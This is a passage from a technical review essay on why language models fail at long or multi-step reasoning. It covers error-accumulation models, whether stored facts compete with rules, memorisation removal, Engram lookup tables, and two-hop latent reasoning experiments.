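But a constant error rate is too simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit their data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, add up over a task. The model gives a wrong token once the total passes a threshold.

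Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q, which is roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. For q = 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely but failed completely in one case.

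This account explains a collapse without assuming that the model lacks a procedure, but it does not establish where the noise comes from. Raju and Netrapalli attribute it to weights that differ slightly from the ideal ones. Interference between overlapping features or too little training on long tasks could have a similar effect. A good fit to the formula does not show which of these causes is responsible.

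If small errors are the problem, correcting them at each step should prevent the collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that did this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted a language model for one move at a time, collected answers until one led by a set number of votes, and discarded replies that seemed unreliable. It completed the puzzle without a mistake. A language model can therefore supply every move, although the system around it divided up the work and caught the errors.

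### Later models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. It sorted each puzzle into difficulty levels, so its results do not translate directly into numbers of disks or pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were reliable at every level, while the others often failed from the second level on. On the checkers puzzle, several models failed at the second level, and GPT-5 Pro lasted longest.

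The stronger models thus solve harder puzzles than the weaker ones, and two of them no longer collapse on River Crossing within the range tested. Utsho and colleagues still interpret the sharp drops elsewhere as a sign of brittle pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. That inference is weak, because on the Tower of Hanoi the chance of success falls sharply even for a model that applies the right rule throughout. This follows from their own description of that chance as roughly p^L, where p is the accuracy of each step and L is the number of steps.

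Their scoring also gives no credit for a correct solution in the wrong format, which may lower some models' scores more than others. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the task short and changed its rules. Models had to decide who won a five-shot penalty shootout in which, for example, missing the net earned a point. The two reasoning models tested got every answer right without worked examples, and the other models averaged about 90%. The reasoning models could therefore reliably follow an unfamiliar rule when they had few events to track.

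## Whether facts and rules compete for the same weights

If stored facts take up capacity that a model needs for rules, then removing the facts or storing them elsewhere should raise its reasoning scores. The training view predicts no such gain, because freeing capacity doesn't give a model a rule it never learned. Researchers have tried both removing and relocating facts, and have worked out, for a simplified task, when a network can hold facts and rules at once.

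### A task that requires both

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, by Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), analyses a task in which each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a fixed rule sets the label to the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers, with weights hidden from the network. For a share ε of the examples, a coin toss determines the label. These random labels represent facts, since a network can only memorise them. The network isn't told which labels are random.

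After training, the researchers test whether the network applies the rule to new examples and whether it still gives the coin-toss labels for the training examples that had them. Ignoring those labels counts as a failure here, although in ordinary statistics they would be errors in the data and a good method would ignore them.

A linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and fit the facts. It computes a weighted sum, just as the rule does, so if its weights match the rule exactly, it gets half of the facts wrong. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, changes the balance between the two, but no setting gives good results on both. With almost none, the classifier fits as many facts as it can, while with a moderate amount it learns the rule best but gets many of the facts wrong.

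The outcome changes if a very wide layer of fixed random weights comes before the trained ones. This layer passes on a linear part of the input, with strength μ₁, and a nonlinear remainder, with strength μ⋆. The linear part carries the rule. The remainder is nearly unrelated from one example to the next, so the network can use it to store an exception without disturbing its other answers. If training minimises the squared error, the regularisation strength λ that is best for learning the rule is

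λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or practically zero where the formula gives a negative number. Suppose 10% of the labels are facts and μ₁ is 1, so that λ = 0.94 − μ⋆². If μ⋆² is 0.94, the network needs almost no regularisation. It recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any network of this type can. If μ⋆² is only 0.5, learning the rule best takes a λ of 0.44, which costs the network some of its facts. If μ⋆² is 2, the network recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. The balance depends on the data too: when half of the labels are facts, μ⋆² has to be 5.28.

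At the balance point, storing the facts only slightly increases the network's error on the rule. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input number, the network misapplies the rule to 20.8% of new examples, while the best possible method would misapply it to 20.1%. The gap widens with more data because the network's error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples per input number, while the best possible error falls as 1/n. Forgetting the facts would not close the gap, because these networks improve at the slower rate whatever the regularisation.

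These results assume unlimited width. In simulations with narrower random layers, networks recalled fewer facts at a given accuracy on the rule, but their performance quickly approached the unlimited-width result as the layer grew. Facts and rules therefore compete in a network that is too narrow, and extra width removes most of the conflict.

### What deeper networks changed

Farné and colleagues then built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, while every picture of a car got a random label. Of the 6,144 training pictures, 1,228 showed cars. Methods that could not learn their own internal representation had the same trade-off as in the theory.

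To test whether learning a representation helps, the researchers trained a two-layer and a four-layer image network with about the same number of weights. They froze everything except the final output weights, refitted those with different amounts of regularisation, and looked for the amount that best separated new cats from new dogs. At that amount, an untrained two-layer network failed to reproduce a large share of the car labels. Training the two-layer network improved both scores but left some conflict between the two tasks. The trained four-layer network still gave every car its assigned label at the amount that was best for cats and dogs.

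The two trained networks were of similar size, so the difference between them came from how training had arranged the representation, not from the number of weights. The study does not establish that depth was responsible. The task may also be easier than it looks, because cars are easy to tell from cats and dogs, and a network can therefore keep its exceptions in a separate region. In a language model, a fact and a rule often concern the same words, which may make them harder to separate.

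### Removing what a model has memorised

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for weights in a real language model that serve only memorisation. Loss curvature measures how sharply prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction. The curvature is high around a single memorised passage because a small change to the weights spoils the recitation. But each passage depends on a different direction, so these directions look almost flat when averaged over a large amount of text, while directions that many kinds of text rely on keep a high curvature.

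The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2-7B. They split selected weight matrices into components, each of which responds to one pattern of inputs and produces one pattern of outputs. Each component's estimated curvature is the product of two averages: how strongly the text activates its input pattern, and how strongly the loss responds to its output pattern. They kept the highest-curvature components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. This worked best when they edited only layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32.

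| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting memorised quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with a source text in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| OpenBookQA, science questions, with the key fact in the prompt | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
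| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The model lost much of its memorized knowledge but could still use facts that appeared in the prompt. Recall fell most for rare facts. Accuracy on who runs a given company fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on each country's largest city hardly changed. Logical reasoning was largely preserved, and some scores rose.

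Those rises are small, and they are the only sign that memorised content had been holding back the language model's reasoning. The gain on true-or-false expressions was 12 questions out of 250. Logical deduction improved with three objects, stayed the same with five and got worse with seven. The average across BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the set of difficult reasoning tasks that includes both, fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. The model also got worse at predicting ordinary text, by about a quarter of a bit per token.

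A stronger sign comes from an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with wrong labels on a tenth of its pictures. When they removed low-curvature components, the classifier gave the memorised wrong label to 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The memorised labels clearly did harm, but they contradicted the rule the classifier was supposed to learn, whereas a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" contradicts no rule of logic.

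Removal also does not test the storage view very well. On that view, facts occupy weights during training in which a rule could have formed. Deleting the facts afterwards frees those weights, but the researchers did not train the model again, so no rule could form there. Removal can show that facts were interfering with rules the model already had. Testing whether facts had kept rules from forming requires keeping facts out of those weights from the start of training.

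### Why arithmetic is the awkward case

Addition is a clear example of a rule, yet the edit damaged it even more than it damaged general knowledge. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, correctly found 80 and 160, and reached 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then answered 260, but the edited model answered 220. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

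Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. A model of this size may have memorised many sums much as it memorises capital cities, so removing memorised content should remove those sums too. Or it may compute sums with precise machinery that most text never uses. Such machinery would have low average curvature even though it implements a rule. The ranking measures how widely a model uses a component, so it cannot distinguish a rarely needed rule from a rarely mentioned fact.

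A comparison with another method fits either explanation. BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of the passages to be forgotten to learn which individual weights to switch off, cut recitation of training passages to 6.0%. The model's score fell only to 61.0% on GSM8K and 76.6% on TriviaQA, so a model can lose specific passages without losing its arithmetic. But BalancedSubnet left 60% of the memorised quotations in place, so it removed a narrower range of content.

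Arithmetic errors also make reasoning scores harder to interpret, because a lower score alone doesn't show whether a model has lost the ability to plan a solution. The edited model's GSM8K score dropped by a third, but in the sheep problem, at least, its plan was intact and only the final sum was wrong.

### A direction between recall and reasoning

Facts and rules may compete when a model produces an answer, even if its weights have room for both. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They collected questions that require recall, such as the capital of the United States, and questions that require reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token before the answer for each kind of question, then subtracted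 the recall average from the reasoning average. The difference is a direction from recall towards reasoning.

GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question needed, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions along this direction in Llama-3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, were near the middle.

The researchers then shifted the activations while the models answered, towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards recall for the others. They chose the size of the shift using separate validation questions.

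| Model | Reasoning questions in MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Recall questions in MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% |

The weights did not change, so the models already had what they needed to produce any gains. This is evidence that a shortage of storage did not cause those particular errors. The result resembles that of the earlier small network, in which memorised answers and a general method for modular addition competed to determine the output.

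Shifts in the opposite direction suggest that the models solve some familiar problems by recall. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the numbers and other details changed. When Hong and colleagues pushed the activations towards recall, scores on GSM-Symbolic fell more than scores on GSM8K, and a slight push raised GSM8K scores a little. They suspect that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training text.

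It is less certain that the direction separates two modes of thought, because reasoning and recall questions also differ in subject, wording and the kind of answer they call for. Part of the shift might only make a model more likely to write out a calculation instead of answering immediately. The gains were also very uneven, with Gemma improving by 15.5 points on one test and 1.6 on another.

### More room at the same cost per token

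Researchers can also test for competition with mixture-of-experts models, because adding experts increases storage without increasing the computation per token. If facts were taking up capacity that rules need, the extra storage should help reasoning at least as much as recall.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues reported the opposite in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024). As they added experts while holding the number of active weights fixed, recall kept improving but reasoning levelled off. They also proved that a model with experts of a certain width cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts it has, although an ordinary network only slightly wider can. On this account, the models had enough storage for reasoning but lacked width, or computation per token.

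Later results are less clear-cut. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, compares an ordinary model with 4.1 billion weights to a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion. Both used 3.8 billion weights per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The larger model scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, against 33.0% for the smaller one, but it also scored 58.4% against 35.5% on GSM8K and 28.3% against 15.2% on MATH. In this case the extra experts helped mathematics at least as much as recall.

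The two findings may be compatible, since reasoning could improve with the first few dozen experts and then level off. Benchmarks such as MATH also require a model to store formulas and standard methods. Each expert is a small network that can specialise in a type of computation as well as store information, so adding experts cannot isolate the effect of storage.

### Moving common phrases into a table

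Cheng and colleagues mainly study Engram, a module that gives a model a separate place to look things up. Standard networks lack this and have to reconstruct familiar phrases by computation. Cheng and colleagues give an example from earlier work, in which a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents only the country Wales in its first layers. It represents a princess of Wales by the fourth layer and identifies Diana only at the sixth.

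At each point in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. A fixed formula called a hash function converts each group into eight row numbers, and the module fetches those rows from large tables of trained numbers. It joins the rows into one list and compares the list with the network's current activations to compute a gate between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the retrieved information by the gate, smooths the result over neighbouring tokens and adds it to the activations. The gate can close if the retrieved phrase doesn't suit the context, which is useful because different phrases sometimes share a row. In *Tensorizing Engram*, Zhou, Gu and colleagues designed a variant to avoid such collisions and to let overlapping phrases share what they have in common.

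The table can be very large without slowing the model, because the model reads only a few rows for each token. To keep the total size of the models the same, Cheng and colleagues gave the table weights that would otherwise have gone to experts. They varied how the weights that a model stores but does not use for a given token were divided between the experts and the table. Prediction was best when the table got 20% to 25% of these weights. In models with about 10 billion weights, this lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. With a much larger table share, the model got worse again because it had too few experts left for computation, but it still matched the version without a table when experts held only about 40% of these weights.

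For the main test, the researchers cut the number of specialised experts in the 26.7-billion-weight model from 72 to 55 and used the 5.7 billion weights this freed for a table. They kept the total size, the number of active weights and the training text the same.

| Test | Experts only | With the table | With a table three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
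| ARC-Challenge, school science | 70.1% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA, facts about named entities | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |

Scores rose more on BBH (5.0 points) than on MMLU (3.0 points), which depends more on knowledge. (The 3.4-point gain that the paper's abstract gives for MMLU is from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test.) The model in the last column has 39.5 billion weights, so its scores do not allow a comparison at equal size.

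### Storage, depth or attention

Moving common patterns out of the main network raised reasoning scores, as the storage view predicts. However, the two models of equal size had the same total storage, because the main network shrank by exactly as many weights as the table received. The move could therefore free room for rules only if the table stored the patterns more compactly than the experts had. In that case, the model should also hold more facts, but the purest tests of recall improved least, by 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA.

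A better explanation is that the table frees up layers. If a model can look up in its second layer who the Princess of Wales is, it has more layers left to work with the answer. Cheng and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into predictions and found that the model with the table approached its final prediction in earlier layers. They also compared activations between the two models and found that the fifth layer of the model with the table was most similar to around the twelfth layer of the model without it.

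That comparison used the final tokens of named entities, where a lookup should save the most work. It doesn't show that the model spent the saved layers on reasoning. A test of where to put the table is more informative. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a table of 1.6 billion weights lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770 when the researchers attached it at the second layer, and helped less as they moved it deeper. The table held the same number of weights in every position, so its position should have made little difference if storage were all that mattered. But the researchers measured prediction loss, not performance on reasoning tests.

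There is also good evidence that the table frees attention. A model that doesn't need attention to piece together neighbouring words can use more of it for distant ones. The researchers trained both models further on long texts, starting the one with the table from an earlier checkpoint so that the two began with equal prediction loss. When several items were hidden in a long text, the model with the table found 97.0% of them, against 84.2% for the other model. On a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments through the text, it scored 87.2% against 77.0%. Neither task needs much stored knowledge, so the gain looks more like an improvement in working memory than in storage.

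Switching off the table in a trained model cut scores on factual tests by 56% to 71%, but scores on reading comprehension by only 7% to 19%. This seems to confirm that facts had moved into the table while the skill of reading stayed in the main network. The split is less clear for reasoning. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, points out that scores in the same experiment fell by 33% on BBH, 38% on GSM8K and 64% on MATH. The drop on MATH was as large as the drop on some of the factual tests.

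The table therefore held more than facts about the world. It may also have held common steps in calculations or the meanings of mathematical phrases, so facts and rules were not cleanly divided between the table and the network. Cheng and colleagues warn that the test puts the main network in a situation that never occurred in training, which can add noise on tasks that mix several abilities. A model that has learned to rely on a table may fail without it, even on tasks it could have learned to do alone.

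One could separate the explanations by giving the model without a table a few extra layers but no extra weights. If its BBH scores rose by the same amount, the depth freed by the table would be enough to explain the gains.

### Later tests and Qwen4

Researchers outside the team that designed Engram found smaller benefits. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without Engram, trained on the same amount of text and with matched numbers of trainable and active weights. At 2.8 billion weights, Engram raised the average score over nine tests from 51.95% to 52.43%, but at 0.92 billion it lowered the average from 45.62% to 45.03%.

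The drop in the smaller model came from a single test, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, on which the score fell from 55.9% to 47.0%. Without BoolQ, the average would have risen by about half a point. None of the nine tests was BBH or a mathematics test, so the experiment did not test the largest gains that DeepSeek reported. The team was also using Engram as a baseline for its own method, which fills the table with activations from a larger, already trained model. That method reached 53.86% at the larger size, so the table's contents evidently matter as well as its size.

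Lookup tables have become part of widely used models. Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of its Qwen4 design in August 2026, with 125 billion weights in the main model and 51 billion more in a table, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The table in Qwen4-Max has 328 billion weights, according to Guyot (2026). Kellogg describes the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B as having 35 billion weights in the main model and 20.5 billion in a table. For each token, the model reads 16 rows of 128 numbers from the table and adds the result in the second layer, the position that worked best in DeepSeek's placement test.

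Alibaba's choice is weak evidence that storing facts leaves less room for rules, because a table is cheap enough to run that a developer might add one even if it did nothing for reasoning. A table can sit in ordinary computer memory instead of the scarce memory on a graphics processor. DeepSeek's researchers found that keeping a table of 100 billion weights in ordinary memory slowed a model by less than 3%.

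Updating such a table is another way to look for competition, because it can add new material without changing the main network. Kellogg cites a study of a related model that compared this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Updating only the table preserved more of the model's skill in mathematics and programming, but the model learned less of the new material. The skills may have survived because the new facts were stored outside the main network, or because the model learned fewer of them.

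## Why two-step questions fail without written steps

A lookup table near the input may help a model reason because it leaves more layers for the steps that follow. Two-hop questions test how much those steps matter, since the second lookup cannot start until the first has finished. A model may correctly name Bob's mother and, when asked about her, her boss, yet still get "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" wrong if it has to answer immediately.

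Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). On *Omanic* (2026), a test that splits multi-hop questions into single steps, direct answers to the full question were right only about 60% of the time, even when every step was answered correctly on its own.

Missing facts cannot explain those errors, but three other problems might. The model may store facts in a form that it cannot use when answering directly. If the usable form takes more room, a larger network should fix the errors. The model may also have too few computing steps, in which case running more steps with the same weights should fix them. Or training may never have taught the model to combine facts, in which case it needs training that does.

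### Three ways to store the answers

In "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", Bob's mother is the bridge entity, the person who links the two facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) compares three schemes a network could use to answer such questions, each requiring a different number of bits.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each has 17 relations, such as mother, boss and best friend, that each point to one of the 1,000. Identifying one person takes log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97, bits. A network could memorise the answer to every two-step question separately and never identify the bridge entity. Each person has 17 × 17 pairs of relations, so there are 289,000 answers, which take 2.88 million bits.

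Storing each of the 17,000 facts once, in a single table, and using the table twice would take much less capacity, only 169,000 bits. But when an ordinary transformer answers directly, information passes through its layers only once. If the model identifies Bob's mother at layer 10 and the fact about her boss is stored in layer 5, it can no longer use that fact.

A network can get around this by keeping two copies of the table, one in earlier layers for the first hop and one in later layers for the second. This takes 339,000 bits. Both copies are necessary because any relation can come first or second. If people asked about mothers' bosses but never about bosses' mothers, the network could store each fact once, with mothers in the earlier layers and bosses in the later ones.

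The schemes also differ in which new questions they can answer. In the table, a fact is "practised" if it appeared in the same position in another two-hop question during training.

| Scheme | Bits | Weights needed at 2 bits each | New question, both facts practised | New question, a fact seen only in one-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every answer | 2.88 million | 1.44 million | Fails | Fails |
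| Two copies of the facts | 339,000 | 169,000 | Succeeds | Fails |
| One reusable table | 169,000 | 85,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

### What small networks learned

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with between 250,000 and 15 million weights on questions about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relations and four other properties, such as birth city and employer. The relations were random, so Ann could be Bob's mother without Bob being her child, and a network could not infer one fact from another. Every fact appeared in a one-hop question, and the networks saw ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question. Only errors on the answers counted towards the loss. Training continued until the loss had almost stopped falling, usually after about 160 billion tokens.

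The researchers kept seven kinds of two-hop question out of the training data. For six of them, they removed every two-hop question that contained certain first people, first relations, bridge people, final attributes, pairings of a first person with a relation, or pairings of a bridge person with an attribute. For the seventh, they removed some complete questions whose parts all appeared elsewhere. When they held out "mother", a network could still learn who everyone's mother was from one-hop questions, but the training data contained no two-hop questions about a mother.

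When the networks answered directly, they could answer complete questions they had not seen, but failed whenever training had left out one of the parts. A network with two copies would show exactly this pattern. A network that had memorised the answers would have failed all seven kinds of question, and one with a reusable table would have passed them all.

The bit counts are also consistent with networks storing each fact twice. Johnston and colleagues used the loss on two-hop questions to estimate how accurately a network performs each lookup. If both lookups use the same table, for example, a probability of 0.81 for the final answer implies about 0.9 for each lookup. When each fact is counted twice, the best networks stored just under 2 bits per parameter, close to the limit that Allen-Zhu and Li found for simple facts. Counting each fact once would give about half that limit, and counting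 every answer separately would give many times the limit.

Other networks learned to write a chain of thought that names the bridge person before giving the answer. They fitted more facts into the same number of weights than two copies of the table would allow, and nearly as many as one reusable table would allow. After the network writes the name of Bob's mother, it starts again at its first layer with that name in its input, so it can use the same table for both hops.

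These networks were less consistent on new questions than we would expect if they used a reusable table. They always generalized to held-out pairings of a bridge person and an attribute, never to held-out first people, and only sometimes to other held-out questions. Johnston and colleagues suspect that a network gives a low probability to any name it has never had to write in that position. So even with written steps, a gap in the training examples can look like an inability to combine facts.

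The evidence from bit counts has weaknesses. On one-hop questions alone, the networks stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter, although earlier runs with different settings had come closer to 2. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about both how much a weight holds and how the networks store the facts. This uncertainty is too small to make it plausible that the networks memorised every answer, which would take more than eight times as much room as storing two copies of the facts. It matters more when deciding between one copy and two, which differ in size only by a factor of two, and the tests on held-out questions are better evidence for that. Networks with 12 layers also gave less consistent results than those with four, possibly because the researchers had tuned the training settings for four.

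Looking inside the networks did not settle the matter either. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* had already reached the two-copy explanation in 2024, partly because its researchers could read the bridge entity from the middle layers. Their networks also failed on new questions when both facts had appeared only in one-hop questions. Johnston and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's activations, and expected them to work better than the earlier method. But the probes detected the bridge person no more easily in networks that generalised than in networks that memorised. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so this result neither refutes nor directly supports the two-copy explanation.

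### When there is no room for a second copy

In the example with 1,000 people, a network with 85,000 to 169,000 weights could store every fact and answer every two-hop question by writing out the steps, but it would be too small to answer all of them directly. In that range, limited storage lowers the score. A larger network has room for both copies. The need for a second copy can therefore explain the gap only in networks where one copy of the relevant facts takes up more than half the storage. Questions with more hops may need more copies, which would widen the range.

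Extra capacity alone did not lead the networks to store a second copy of a fact. No network of any size could use a fact in a position where it had never appeared in training. A direct answer needs the second copy because of the order of the layers, but only the training signal explains why a network with room for that copy fails to make it.

Storage and training can also combine to trap a small network. In another experiment, Johnston and colleagues gave each person four relations instead of 17 but kept the mix at ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. With fewer different two-hop questions, any given one came up 2.5 times as often as any given one-hop question, compared with about 0.6 times as often with 17 relations. Memorising two-hop answers was now the quickest way to lower the loss.

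The small networks memorised answers until they were full. They learned little about the one-hop questions and could not answer any of the held-out questions. Storing two copies of the facts would have taken about half as much room as the memorised answers. But to reach that solution, a network would first have had to overwrite some of those answers, which would have raised the loss that gradient descent is designed to reduce.

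Such a network was already large enough for a much better solution, and a different mix of questions might have let it find one, as the networks with 17 relations did. Its low score would still look like a storage limit, and a larger network might well do better.

### Invented facts and familiar facts

Large pretrained models show a similar pattern. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models combined these facts well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. They could not have memorised the answers to questions about invented facts, so their correct direct answers are good evidence of latent reasoning.

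The difference would make sense if the network stored familiar facts twice. Ordinary text mentions a familiar fact in many contexts, and some of these might lead the network to store it in later layers as well as earlier ones. Fine-tuning on a few statements may store a new fact in only one place. But familiar facts also differ from invented ones in other ways, including how often they appeared in training.

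*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites studies finding that when models get two-hop questions wrong, they have often retrieved the right bridge entity, but their higher layers don't use it. One would expect this if the second fact is stored too early in the network. It could also happen if the network identifies the bridge entity too late, leaving too few layers to use it. In either case, the weights contain both facts.

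Training can target the missing step. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method that gives a model direct feedback on its latent steps. On two-hop questions, the method performed about as well as chain of thought and ran faster. When the fine-tuning data contained all the necessary facts, it beat other methods without chain of thought by more than 20%. The method adds both latent steps and feedback, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

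### Running the same layers again

Researchers can add computing steps without adding weights by sending the activations through the same layers several times. A looped 24-layer model that runs four times performs 96 rounds of computation with the weights of 24 layers. On its second pass, it can also return to a fact stored in an early layer, which an ordinary transformer cannot do when it answers without written steps.

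In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models, which run the same layers several times, on 7.7 trillion tokens. These models, called Ouro, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the looped models were much better at tasks that required combining facts.

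Comparing looped and ordinary models separates storage from computing steps more cleanly than comparing small and large models, which differ in both. Looping added no storage, so the ordinary models' lower scores cannot have come from holding fewer bits in total. Zhu and colleagues also report that the two Ouro models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion weights on most benchmarks. At 2 bits per weight, the smaller Ouro model can hold 2.8 billion bits, while a model with 4 billion weights can hold 8 billion. But other developers had trained the larger models on different data, so the controlled experiments are more convincing.

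The storage view could still explain why looping helps. Looping lets one table serve both hops, so a looped model may need only half as much storage for the same questions. This could be tested with a set of facts so small that two copies would leave most of the weights free. If looping still helped, saving storage could not be the reason. Comparing the looped model with an ordinary one that has 96 separate layers would then show whether the benefit comes from the extra rounds or from returning to the same facts.

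Looping makes a reusable table possible, but training may not produce one. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested an ordinary transformer, a looped one and a variant called DiscoLoop on two-hop questions whose bridge entities had appeared in no two-hop training example. All three answered almost none of the questions. Johnston's networks had failed a similar test with held-out bridge people.

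Zhang and Chen then built a family of looped models called Baton. After the first loop, a Baton model passes the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when a network first reads it. Two of the three Baton variants answered the questions almost perfectly when training rewarded only correct answers. A plausible reason is that the network looks up stored facts using names in the form in which they enter the first layer. In an ordinary looped model, the second loop receives the bridge entity in some other form, so the lookup may fail even though the model has stored the fact.

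Ordinary language models, though, learn to predict every token, not just the answers to questions. When Zhang and Chen trained Baton this way, its accuracy on the same questions rose and then declined. The model could still recall both facts, but it increasingly failed at the second hop. Zhang and Chen split the training updates into three parts and removed the two that depended on the particular training examples. This raised the peak accuracy, but accuracy still declined afterward.

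This is strong evidence for the training view, because the same design lost an ability that it had enough capacity and steps to perform. It also raises doubt about earlier experiments. Johnston's networks, like those in other controlled studies of latent two-hop reasoning, learned only from errors on the answers. Combining facts may be easier to learn that way than when a model must also predict the rest of the text.

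### Two hops in seven sentences

If storing the facts were the main difficulty, it should disappear when the prompt supplies them. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who measured the 2-bit limit with Li, tested this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2025). The study used 64 models with between 1.3 and 8 billion weights, nearly all trained on a trillion tokens each. Some were transformers, and others were linear models, which compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory.

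The prompt for the two-hop test gives three people's birth years. It then introduces three more people, each described only as born in the same year as one of the first three, and ends with an incomplete sentence about the birth year of one of the added people. The facts and the question total only seven sentences, or about 100 tokens. Guessing among the three years gives a score of 33.3%.

Nearly every model scored within five points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%. Allowing for lucky guesses, they solved about a quarter of the questions. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. On a similar test where the prompt stated the birth year directly, every model scored at least 99% without the unrelated text, so the models could read the question and recall a stated year. Versions with cities, colleges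 or different wording gave similar results.

Limited storage in the weights cannot explain these failures, because the models did not need any stored facts about the people. Working memory is also an unlikely cause. Transformers keep every token of the prompt available, and Allen-Zhu calculates that even the linear models had far more memory than a few names and years require.

A shortage of layers also seems unlikely to be the cause. The models had 24 to 32 layers. In earlier experiments, a much smaller transformer, with fewer than 100 million weights, learned to follow chains of lookups almost perfectly when its training data contained many such problems. It included Canon layers, which let each token draw directly on the three tokens before it. The large transformers with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to match ordinary ones on MMLU, but at 8 billion weights they still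 did not solve two-hop questions reliably.

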